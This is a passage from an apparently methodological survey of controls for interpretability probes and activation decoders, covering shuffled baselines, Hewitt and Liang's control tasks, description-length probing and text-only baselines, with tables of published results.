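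The choice matters less when there are many possible answers. Brauer and colleagues tested 95 elements and three letter positions, which gives 285 element questions. Only 2 of the other 284 questions share a question's element, so a random donor would have the same target about 0.7% of the time. This is still enough to affect a shuffled score of 1%, so researchers should report which rule they used.

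### Real and shuffled accuracy

Brauer and colleagues ran the control with ten dots of filler on the three tasks that require recalling facts, and with six filler conditions on the equations. The table gives Sonnet's results with the neutral prompt, except in the last row, where the researchers checked the top numeric tokens without a judge.

| Model and task | Guesses allowed | Real accuracy | Shuffled accuracy |
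|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, one fact | 1 | 84.3% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek V3, one fact | 10 | 98.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek V3, two facts | 2 | 82.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2, two facts | 2 | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3, element names | 1 | 86.4% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K2, element names | 1 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek V3, capitals | 1 | 69.3% | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2, capitals | 1 | 62.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3, middle value of the equations | 5 | 94.8% | 1.3% |

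The gaps are too large for the judge's general knowledge and the prompt's wording to explain the real scores on their own. The judge also needed a list from the right example. The small rates that remain under shuffling come partly from coincidental matches.

The control also helps interpret the effect of hints in the prompt. When the prompt told Sonnet to look for a city, its first-guess accuracy on capitals rose from 69.3% to 87.6% for DeepSeek V3 and from 62.1% to 84.3% for Kimi K2. Accuracy on shuffled lists stayed between 0% and 0.5%, so the hint helped Sonnet read the right list without helping it guess the capital from a wrong one.

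A low decoding accuracy can still be well above chance. In the equations task, the starting value appears in the prompt, but it was among the top five numeric tokens in only 21.9% of examples. The next step, that value multiplied by two or three, was among them in 41.8%. The shuffled rates were 1.3% and 1.7%, so the filler positions hold some information about both numbers, though much less than about the middle value, which reached 94.8%.

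### Lists that mislead the judge

A judge given a donor's list scores lower than a judge with no list if it follows the donor instead of making a good guess. On the continents task, a judge that followed its donors' lists would score 41.4%, while a judge that had no list and always answered "Europe" would score 60%.

The element questions also have shuffled rates below the guessing rate. Ten different guesses among 95 equally common elements would include the target 10.5% of the time. With the prompt that asked for a chemical element, the shuffled ten-guess rate on DeepSeek V3 was 2.5% with both judges. On Kimi K2, it was 4.2% with Haiku as judge and 5.5% with Sonnet. If one guess goes to the donor's element, the other nine would still include the target 9.6% of the time, so this explains little of the shortfall.

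More likely, the judges named fewer than ten elements. The ten-guess rate equals the five-guess rate in all four cases, whereas five more elements per example would have added about 12 hits in a group of 236. The prompt asks for *up to* ten alternatives, and a judge whose list points clearly to uranium has little reason to name nine others. A judge with no evidence might use all ten guesses and score higher as a result.

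The researcher can check this by adding a condition in which no example lies behind the list. She can do it in two ways:

- **An empty list** leaves the judge with only its prompt and general knowledge.
- **A generic list** contains the tokens with the highest average scores across all examples. The pipeline already computes these averages in order to subtract them. The list keeps hints about the task, such as formatting words and common numerals, without favouring any one example.

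The prompt for this condition should require a full set of different guesses. If it allows "null", a cautious judge will decline to answer and score zero, which doesn't show how well it can guess. Running the judge with "null" allowed is still worthwhile as a separate test of how readily it invents an answer. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) used a similar test when it asked Claude to work out a network's task from its weights. Some networks were untrained, and the prompt always offered "untrained / random weights" as an answer, so a confident description of a task for one of those networks would have come from Claude's prior expectations.

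Running the judge without an example's list takes very little compute, because every example gets the same input. A few dozen calls would show which answers the judge tends to give, and the researcher could score those answers against all the targets. The chance level for the claim that the lists identify the target should then be the highest of the shuffled score, the score without an example's list, and the calculated guessing rate.

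Researchers who decode speech from brain activity face the same problem, because their systems also pass uncertain evidence to a language model. *Brain-to-text* describes a system that recognises speech sounds in electrical recordings from the brain's surface and uses a dictionary and a language model to turn them into phrases. To test what the dictionary and language model could do alone, the researchers shifted the training recordings by half their length but left the labels in place, so the sound models learned from realistic brain signals that didn't match the labels. This control is closer to a generic list than to a donor's list, because models trained on mismatched data have little basis for favouring a particular wrong phrase.

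*Brain-CLIPLM* reconstructs sentences from EEG recordings by decoding a few key words and having a language model write a sentence around them. When the researchers randomised the key words, the language model still wrote grammatical sentences, but the system became much worse at picking the correct sentence from a fixed set. A judge given another example's token list can likewise write a convincing explanation, so researchers have to score its answers against the targets.

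### Where the judge gets the numbers

Shuffling replaces the whole list, so it cannot show which tokens the judge relied on. Brauer and colleagues ran two further controls on two-fact addition, with Sonnet as the judge. In one, they removed every token that wasn't a number. In the other, they kept the words but replaced the two correct atomic numbers, wherever they appeared, with random whole numbers from 1 to 100.

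| What Sonnet received | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| Numbers only | 36.4% | 73.1% |
| Correct atomic numbers replaced | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Another example's list (ten dots only) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No judge, top two numeric tokens | 35.2% | 74.1% |

The same DeepSeek V3 result thus has two null baselines. Substituting another example's list removes both the correct numbers and the correct element names, and gives 0%. Replacing only the numbers gives 39.2%, because the names remain and a judge with knowledge of chemistry can use "tungsten" almost as well as its atomic number, 74.

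The two baselines test different claims. The real accuracy has to beat the shuffled baseline of 0% to support the claim that the list identifies this example's two atomic numbers. That may be enough for a safety auditor who wants to know what a model was computing, because she doesn't care whether the activations expressed 74 as a number or as the name of a metal. The accuracy has to beat the other baseline, 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2, to support the claim that the numbers themselves appear in the list and the judge depends on them. It beats that baseline by 43 percentage points on DeepSeek V3 and 62 on Kimi K2.

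Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge selects from numbers already in the list rather than generating them. On this reading, the element names help it decide which numbers to choose. The large drop after they replaced the correct numbers supports this, as does the position of the numbers in the lists. In the 946 DeepSeek V3 examples where the top two numeric tokens missed at least one atomic number, the first atomic number was in the list 92.5% of the time and the second 77.0% of the time, typically in third place among the numbers.

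The numbers-only control is less decisive because its result fits another explanation equally well. If the judge infers 74 from "tungsten", removing the names also prevents that inference, and the judge's accuracy falls to what it can get from reading the top of the list.

The 39.2% is hard to explain by selection alone, because the random replacements would almost never recreate the correct pair. In about two-fifths of the DeepSeek V3 examples, Sonnet must therefore have worked out at least one of the numbers. It could have converted element names into atomic numbers, or subtracted one number from a sum in the list to find the other. The replacements may also have misled it, much as donors' lists do, so 39.2% may underestimate how often it can work out both numbers. Deleting the correct numbers without replacing them would avoid this problem.

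The published figures for the full lists support the same conclusion. The top two numeric tokens were both correct in 514 of the 1,460 DeepSeek V3 examples. In the other 946, the second atomic number was present in 77.0%, so the lists can have contained both numbers in at most 85.1% of all examples. Sonnet included both in its first three guesses in 91.0% of examples, and in its first ten in 95.5%. So in at least one example in ten, Sonnet guessed a correct number that the list did not contain as a numeral. Some of these numbers may have appeared in a form that the count missed, such as a Chinese numeral, and a few could be lucky guesses, but Sonnet more likely got most of them by converting element names into numbers.

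For DeepSeek V3, the judge probably does both, and these controls can't measure the proportion. The case for selection is stronger for Kimi K2, where Sonnet reached 73.1% from the numbers alone. It is strongest for the equations, because their nonsense variable names gave the judge nothing to convert.

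## Shuffled labels and control tasks for trained probes

The judge in the filler-token study already knew chemistry, so the researchers could test it by swapping lists. A trained probe, however, learns its task from labels. To find out what it would score without a real link between activations and targets, researchers have to change the labels, retrain the probe and score it against the changed labels.

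A shuffled-label control permutes the targets across examples, while a control task gives every occurrence of a word type (a distinct word) the same random label. The two are easy to confuse, but the same probe can score very differently on them.

### One probe under both controls

Suppose the 1,000 sentences in the invented experiment name 50 countries, with 20 sentences per country, half for training and half for testing. Suppose also that the probe can only identify each country's name, which it does perfectly, and output the most common label for that country in the training set.

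| Labels used for training and scoring | Accuracy on the test half |
|---|---|
| Real continents | 100% |
| Continents permuted across sentences | just under 60% |
| One random continent per country | 100% |

After the permutation, Kenya's ten training sentences are labelled with a mixture of continents that doesn't predict the labels of its ten test sentences. "Europe" is the most common training label for nearly every country, so the probe almost always predicts "Europe" and scores close to the 60% base rate. In the control task, the probe memorises 50 arbitrary country-label pairs and applies them to new sentences without error.

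A researcher who ran only the shuffled-label control would see 100% accuracy against a 60% baseline and might conclude that the activations encode geographical information. The control task shows that this probe could have reached 100% by memorising names.

### Faults that shuffled labels reveal

When a researcher permutes labels across the whole dataset, the probe has nothing to learn that carries over to new examples. If its held-out accuracy is still clearly above the base rate, the experiment is probably flawed. She may have scored the probe on examples from its training set, where it can memorise any labels, or used the test labels to choose the layer, the input features or the strength of regularisation. The control reveals such choices only if she repeats them with the permuted labels, for example by again picking the best of 32 layers by test accuracy.

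Permuting labels row by row can miss duplicates split between the training and test sets. Suppose the 1,000 sentences are 500 sentences that each appear twice, and the researcher divides the rows at random. If she permutes the labels by row, the two copies of a sentence get unrelated labels, so memorising one doesn't help with the other and the score stays near 60%. If she permutes labels across the 500 distinct sentences and gives both copies the same label, a probe can get about half the test rows right from memory and 60% of the rest by answering "Europe", for a total of about 80%. Only the second method reveals the faulty split, so she should permute labels across groups of rows that share a label in the real data, such as copies of a sentence.

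A baseline far below chance can also point to a faulty split. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained probes on video question-answering models to predict whether the frames shown so far contained the evidence needed to answer the question. In one of their datasets, every clip appears twice, once with a question that can be answered from the clip and once with a question that can't. A probe trained on the raw image data, without the question, should therefore have an AUROC of 0.5. It did when both copies of a clip were kept on the same side of the train-test split, but its AUROC was 0.069 when the copies could fall on opposite sides. The probe had learned to give a clip the label of its training copy, and the test copy always had the opposite label. Those labels were real, but shuffling labels within such pairs would cause the same problem.

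### How Hewitt and Liang built a control task

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers above a layer of context-independent word vectors. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The training set had 39,832 sentences.

Hewitt and Liang require two properties of a control task. *Structure* means that the word type alone determines the label, and *randomness* means that each type's label is drawn independently at random. For each word type, they drew a part-of-speech tag with probabilities matching the tags' frequencies in the text, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If they drew the adjective tag for "walk", the word had that tag in both "a long walk" and "they walk". The control task therefore uses the same 45 tags as the real task, in similar proportions,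 but knowing grammar doesn't help. The probe has to identify the word from its activations and memorize its tag.

The best possible score on a control task is usually below 100%, because a probe can't know the random tag of a word that was absent from its training data. If a share s of the test tokens are words that also occur in the training data, and the probe guesses right on a share c of the others, the ceiling is

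s + (1 − s)c

With s = 95% and c = 10%, the ceiling is 95.5%. A dataset with many rare words has a lower ceiling, which can raise selectivity (the real accuracy minus the control accuracy) even if the probe doesn't change.

Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with hidden layers of 1,000 units by default. The table gives accuracies on ELMo's first recurrent layer.

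| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One-layer MLP, default | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One-layer MLP, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One-layer MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The default MLP beat the default linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise words.

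A linear probe limited to rank 10 must compress each activation vector into ten numbers and compute all 45 tag scores from them. A hidden layer of ten units restricts an MLP similarly. These limits lowered accuracy on the real tags by at most 0.2 points, but lowered control accuracy by 7 points for the linear probe and 12 for the MLP. The probes can presumably still predict the real tags after compression because words with the same part of speech have similar activations, while words that share a random tag have nothing else in common.

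Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time. It made the linear probe more selective but not the MLPs. Training on far fewer sentences raised selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang expected this because general rules should take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary ones. But part of the increase may occur simply because a smaller training set contains fewer of the test words, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task.

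They also built a control task for syntax, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. They randomly assigned each word type one of three rules that work for sentences of any length: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A one-layer MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. Memorising one of three rules for each word type is probably easier than memorising one of 45 tags, so the selectivities for syntax and tagging are not comparable.

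### Reading a selectivity score

The control task measures how well a probe can memorise when it has no alternative. With the real tags, the probe can use both word identity and grammatical information, and many words are easy to tag with either. A selectivity of 26.0 therefore does not mean that 71.2 points of the accuracy came from memorisation and the other 26.0 from grammatical information in ELMo's representations. A probe with low selectivity may still have relied on grammatical information, but its accuracy is poor evidence that it did.

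In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often mistagged the word ending in *-s* as a plural proper noun, which the linear probe did less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which would mean that part of the distinction came from the probe.

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first recurrent layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 and 31.4). The higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which gives the probe a better shortcut. This explanation assumes that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

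### When control tasks and random weights disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this dependence matters. They replaced the probe with a prompt containing a sentence followed by the word to tag, and had GPT-2, a small language model, predict a symbol for the tag. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors in front of the prompt. Because this method has no separate classifier, they expected it to contribute little task knowledge of its own.

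A test on GPT-2 with random weights seemed to confirm this. Prompting scored 13.14% on the real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, while a logistic regression probe reached 38.84% and an MLP 47.89%. On the control task, prompting went from the lowest score of the three to the highest, while the MLP still scored above logistic regression.

| Method | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity | Control task, random weights |
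|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 35.76% |
| MLP | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 7.66% |

Prompting was the least selective of the three methods. Shuffling the real tags item by item would have hidden the differences between methods, because none would have had an expected accuracy above 12.58%. The last column shows that all three methods did worse on the same random tags when GPT-2 had random weights, so the researchers rejected the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone.

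Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, which is true in the sense that the language model has never encountered the random tags. But the probe can apply the tags it has memorised only if it can identify the word from the activations. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

The random tags are not in GPT-2's weights, so a prefix that gets 74.48% of them right must have stored a large arbitrary dictionary. It could do this when the trained GPT-2 supplied word identities in a usable form, which the network with random weights apparently did not. The test on random weights therefore underestimated how much the prefix can memorise, and 74.48% is the more relevant figure for a claim about the trained GPT-2.

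### Measuring the effort in bits

Hewitt and Liang made probes more selective by adjusting their size by hand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, keep the large probe and measure how much it has to learn. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that gives label yᵢ a probability p based on activations xᵢ, sending all the labels costs

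−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. Without a probe, each of the 45 tags takes log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.

Bob also needs the probe, and Voita and Titov account for this in two ways. Their variational code adds the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that don't have to be precise. In their online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. They retrain after each block, and the total sent roughly doubles each time until Bob has all the labels. If the probe can learn a pattern from a few examples, all the later blocks take fewer bits.

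They applied both codes to one of Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Each cell gives the result for the real tags, then for the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7%, 96.3% | 163, 267 | 173, 302 |
| 1 | 97.5%, 91.9% | 85, 470 | 96, 515 |
| 2 | 97.3%, 89.4% | 103, 612 | 115, 717 |

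Encoding the 950,028 training tags without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on real and random tags differ by only 5.6 percentage points, but the random tags take 5.5 times as many bits as the real ones under the variational code. The probe can learn both sets of tags, but the random ones require a much more complicated rule.

The two measures disagree most at layer 0. The word vectors there identify words well but contain no context, so the probe can't tell whether "walk" is a noun or a verb in a particular sentence. It scores higher on the random tags, which never depend on context, so selectivity is −2.6. The real tags still take fewer bits, probably because words with the same part of speech tend to have similar vectors.

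Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the labels, and Voita and Titov note that it limits how much any code can save. If the activations identify the word, they also determine its random tag, so their mutual information with the control labels is as high as it can be. Mutual information therefore can't separate a grammatical pattern from an arbitrary one that depends on the word, but description length can, because it reflects how hard the rule is to learn.

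A description length still needs a control, because 85 kilobits, like 97.5% accuracy, means little on its own. It also depends on choices such as block sizes. Voita and Titov report that description length was stable across ten probe configurations, while accuracy was not. The online code is simple to add to an existing experiment because it only requires retraining an ordinary probe on increasingly large parts of the data.

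### Data without repeated words

In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for part-of-speech tagging in six languages and applied it to seven language models. Selectivity was positive at every layer in five of the languages but not in Igbo. They attribute the Igbo result to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data.

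The ceiling on control accuracy differs between languages. isiXhosa, for example, packs a lot of grammar into each word, so a test set is likely to contain many word forms that the training set lacks. This lowers control accuracy and can raise selectivity. A researcher who compares languages should therefore report the share of test tokens that also occur in training.

Aduah and Meyer could not use a control task for classifying news articles by topic, because the label belongs to a whole text rather than to a word. They also saw no obvious way to build one for named entities, which can span several words. They used untrained networks as the baseline for both tasks. A control task needs a unit that recurs across the training and test data, so that the probe can memorise its label. That unit could also be a speaker, a prompt template or a position in a sequence instead of a word.

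### Shuffling labels that come in groups

Many datasets contain groups of related examples, such as the tokens of one sequence or several clips from one video. Permuting labels across the whole dataset breaks every relationship, including some the researcher may want to keep.

In the bracket task described earlier, guessing from a token's position alone gave the correct number of open brackets 24.2% of the time. Jiang kept position informative in the control by giving each input the complete list of depths from another input, in the original order. If Jiang had shuffled the tokens' labels individually, the control probe could not have used position. The baseline would have been lower, and the real probe's margin over it would have included accuracy due to position alone.

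Jiang also divided the sequences into training and test sets before separating them into tokens. Otherwise, a probe could train on one token and be tested on its neighbour, which has almost the same history and a depth that differs by only one. The whole-sequence method requires sequences of equal length, or a rule for trimming the longer ones.

Researchers can also shuffle labels only within groups. This keeps each group's base rate, which can leave the control's accuracy well above the usual chance level. Suppose 80 of the 100 examples in group A are positive, and 20 of the 100 in group B. Shuffling within groups leaves these counts unchanged, so a probe that detects only the group, and predicts "positive" for A and "negative" for B, is still right 80% of the time.

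Its AUROC also rises. If we pick one positive and one negative example at random, there are three possibilities:

- The positive is from A and the negative from B in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and the probe ranks them correctly.
- Both are from the same group in 32% of pairs. The probe gives them equal scores, which counts as half right.
- The positive is from B and the negative from A in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of pairs, and the probe ranks them wrongly.

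The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Shuffling across all 200 examples would have given 0.5. If the real probe scored 0.85, it would beat the first baseline by 0.05 and the second by 0.35. A score above 0.5 shows that the activations carry information about the label, though that information may only be the group. To show that the probe separates positives from negatives within a group, its score has to exceed 0.80. The researcher can also calculate the AUROC within each group and average the results, which brings the null back to 0.5 because knowing the group no longer helps.

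Ben-Ami and colleagues found this effect in one of their nine main experiments. When they shuffled labels within groups, the control probe's AUROC was 0.578 in that experiment and between 0.484 and 0.524 in the other eight. The share of examples with enough evidence varied between the sources of the videos, and the probe could recognise the source. Splitting the data by video did not prevent this, because a probe can recognise a source even in videos it has not seen. For example, two groups of equal size with positive rates of 57.8% and 42.2% would produce the same AUROC of 0.578. The real probe scored 0.827, so it exceeded its null by 0.249 rather than the 0.327 that a comparison with 0.5 would give.

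### Two controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used token positions both as groups and as something to memorise. They had two language models solve problems in writing and saved the activations at each token. They then inserted each saved state into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the model answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained a linear probe to predict this label from the state. Earlier work had found that states from early positions recover the answer more often than those from late ones, so a probe might succeed by detecting a state's position.

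One of their controls gives all states at a given position the same random label, which is Hewitt and Liang's control task with positions in place of words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves that position's success rate. The table gives average AUROCs over 25 tasks.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
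| Shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second row tests the probes' capacity, using a stronger link between position and label than the real data contain. A probe that could identify every position exactly and memorise its label would score 1.0 in this row. These probes scored about 0.6, so they could do this only to a limited extent. In the last row, even perfect knowledge of the position helps only as far as success rates differ between positions. The last row is therefore the chance level for the claim that the probe distinguishes states at the same position.

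On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the order of the two controls was reversed, with the within-position shuffle scoring higher than the random position labels. Subtracting the published selectivities from the real AUROCs gives control AUROCs of 0.574 for the shuffle and 0.554 for the random labels on LLaMA, and 0.592 and 0.539 on Qwen. Real differences in success rate between positions apparently helped the probe more on GSM8K than on the other tasks.

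Mehrafarin and Konstas report that all 50 probes, one for each model and task, beat the within-position shuffle. Qwen's result on causal judgement questions is weaker than it looks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042, so the control scored 0.482. Much of the apparent gain comes from the control falling below 0.5 by chance, and the probe's score varied by about 0.05 between parts of the data.

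Neither control accounts for differences between questions. Some questions may have many more recovering states than others, and the probe could score higher by recognising easy questions. Shuffling within positions mixes labels from different questions, so it removes this advantage from the control. To measure the advantage, the researcher would have to shuffle labels among the states within each question. This would keep each question's success rate and show how well a probe could do from the question alone.

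## Text-only baselines: what can be predicted without the activations

Shuffling token lists or labels breaks the link between an example's target and both its activations and its text. A decoder that only recovered the text from the activations, and then answered from the text, would therefore still easily beat the shuffled baseline. To find out how much of the decoder's accuracy the text can account for, the researcher has to predict the same targets from the text alone.

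### Activations hold no more information than the input

A network computes its activations from its input, and Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an awkward conclusion from this. They treated probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between the activations and the target. A theorem called the data-processing inequality states that applying a function to some data can't add information about anything else. If T is the target, S the sentence and R the activations for all its tokens, then

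I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues also assumed that no two sentences produce identical activations. This is a mild assumption if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic, because activations can take far more values than there are sentences. Some function g can then turn the activations back into the sentence, and applying the theorem to g gives

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; g(R)) = I(T; S)

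The activations and the sentence therefore contain the same amount of information about the target. If a probe should measure mutual information, searching a sentence's activations for grammar is pointless, because the answer is known in advance.

For a more informative comparison, Pimentel and colleagues proposed control functions, which change the activations where a control task changes the labels. Theirs reduced each activation to the identity of its word and then looked up a fixed vector for that word. They called the resulting loss of information the gain, since it is what the context adds to the word:

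gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, an early transformer, in eleven languages. With fastText word vectors as the control, the gain for parts of speech in English was 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. It was 0.27 bits in Korean and −0.13 bits in Turkish, and it was positive in only five languages. A true gain can't be negative, so the negative estimates must come from probes that failed to extract everything from a finite training set. With perfect probes, the gain would be a fact about language, not BERT, because it would measure how much information a sentence adds about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself.

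*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) later argued that changing the labels and changing the activations are equivalent controls if the change is random.

A network can change how easily a decoder extracts the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document and its decrypted version, which hold the same information about the document's topic, though a reader without the key can use only the decrypted one. They therefore measure usable information, the amount that a restricted family of predictors, such as linear probes, can extract. A network's processing can increase usable information even though it can't increase mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters and urge researchers to define it more precisely. Voita and Titov's description lengths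 are one way to measure it.

The accuracy of a text-only baseline depends on the predictor. An unlimited predictor would do at least as well from the text as any decoder could from the activations, so the researcher has to choose a predictor whose abilities suit her claim.

### From word counts to a language model

| Predictor | What it receives | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | The number of times each word occurs | Vocabulary, but not word order |
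| Input embeddings | The model's own token vectors, before its first layer | Vocabulary and similarities between words |
| Separate language model | The full text and a question about it | Word order, context and general knowledge |

In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) used the two weaker predictors in a study of emotions. They ran 4,000 short descriptions of emotional situations, 400 for each of ten emotions, through Llama 3.2 3B and averaged the activations over each description's tokens. At every layer, they trained a linear probe on 80% of the descriptions to predict the emotion, then chose the best layer by cross-validation within that 80%. Their word-count baseline used TF-IDF, which gives less weight to words that occur in many texts.

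| Predictor | Accuracy on the other 20% |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Linear probe on input embeddings | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Linear probe on layer 11 | 63.6% |

The layer-11 probe beat the shuffled-label control by 53 percentage points but beat word counts by only 9, or about 72 of the 800 test descriptions. Word counts alone therefore achieved most of the probe's accuracy above chance. Some descriptions name the feeling, such as one in the "afraid" category whose writer was "scared" by a mountain lion. The probe's chance-corrected score is 0.60 when the baseline is the 10% chance level and 0.20 when the baseline is word counts.

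Input embeddings are the better baseline for testing whether the model's processing made emotions easier to decode, because they use the same kind of probe and vectors of the same length. The probe on activations was 9.1 points more accurate than the probe on embeddings. With 80 labelled descriptions per emotion, the activation probe reached 58.7%, more than word counts reached with 320. But beating these baselines doesn't show that an observer would need the activations to identify the emotion, because a language model that read the descriptions might do better than 63.6%.

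The gain over word counts also varied between pairs of emotions. Bollepally and colleagues separated "furious" from "grateful" with 98.0% accuracy using probes on activations, compared with 87.5% using word counts. For "afraid" and "terrified", accuracy was 60.3% with activations and 61.4% with word counts.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, also found word counts harder to beat than shuffled labels. They probed five language models for factors people consider when assigning blame, such as whether someone acted intentionally. The probes beat the shuffled-label control in all five models. They also beat word counts across most layers in the three largest, but Yu and colleagues don't claim this for the other two. For part of the data, the researchers tested the probes on types of scenario absent from training. This probably made the word-count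 baseline easier to beat, since vocabulary from one type of scenario may not help with another.

Researchers need a text-only baseline even when they define the target from the activations. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) divided sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, put labelled examples in the model's prompt, and asked it to label new sentences. They took its success as evidence that it could monitor its own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained linear probes on the average input embeddings of the same sentences, and these probes matched or beat the model. The text could predict the labels because the activations that defined them were computed from the text.

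Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment whose target was how strongly a model favored a fact it had learned, or a false alternative in its prompt. Their probes received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome". For Gemma 3 27B, the probes scored 0.57 on the learned fact and 0.50 on the alternative, compared with 0.48 and 0.42 for the model itself. The probes were trained on a balanced selection of 450 examples, while the model had 30 in its prompt, so the scores don't establish which performs better. They do show that the embeddings of the two names were enough to reach the model's accuracy.

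### Giving the reader the text instead of the activations

Word counts are too weak a baseline for a decoder that is a language model, because it can understand text and has general knowledge. A fairer baseline gives the same language model the text instead of the activations. Li and colleagues did this for two decoding methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Only LIT trains the model that reads the activations. In both, that model started as a copy of the model that produced them. They tested six kinds of fact, including a country's currency, an athlete's sport and the company that makes a product.

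| Method | What the reader receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all input tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of the last input token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies over the six kinds of fact. Patchscopes scored lowest, even though it got credit if any of its outputs contained a correct answer. With Llama, LIT did better than the text-only baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). LIT's training also made its answers brief. This helped because only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted, and it may explain some of LIT's better results.

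The text is enough to answer these questions, but the text-only scores don't show whether a reader could recover it from the activations. To test that, Li and colleagues trained an inverter, a model that reconstructs input text from activations, on 8.8 million passages. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. With the activations of all tokens at layer 15, this method averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With one token's activation, the method averaged about 0.3 using the better of their inverters, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes when it inserted that activation at a single layer. LIT and Patchscopes could therefore get scores like these by recovering the text, although the experiment doesn't show that they do.

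In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an inverter trained only to reconstruct the source text scored 0.411 on a set of questions, while two readers trained to answer questions from activations scored 0.433 and 0.516. The readers may have extracted information that the reconstruction lost, but the inverter also had no way to learn which details the questions would cover.

Li and colleagues also used their invented people to test whether a reader reports the other model's knowledge or its own. They trained the model under study, but not the reader, on facts about these people. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, against 36% for the text-only baseline. In a version that assigned the same attributes at random, LIT's score fell to 3%. The reader's answers matched the stereotyped facts better than the random ones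 that the model under study had learned.

In a third version, where the attributes were invented too, every method scored zero. This was a harsh test, because the reader had to produce answers that were not in its training data. Two later tests therefore trained the reader on the invented facts. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 over the six attributes and LIT 0.24 when both models were trained on the facts, and 0.37 and 0.27 when only the reader was. Training the model under study on the facts made no visible difference to the scores.

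### Targets that are not in the text

Pimentel and colleagues' argument applies to one fixed network. When several networks process the same text, their activations can reveal which network produced them, but the text can't. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this design with fine-tuned copies of a language model, each trained to hint at a different secret word without saying it. When three copies of one base model processed identical text, the decoder's descriptions of their activations gave three different secret words. A decoder that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer each time.

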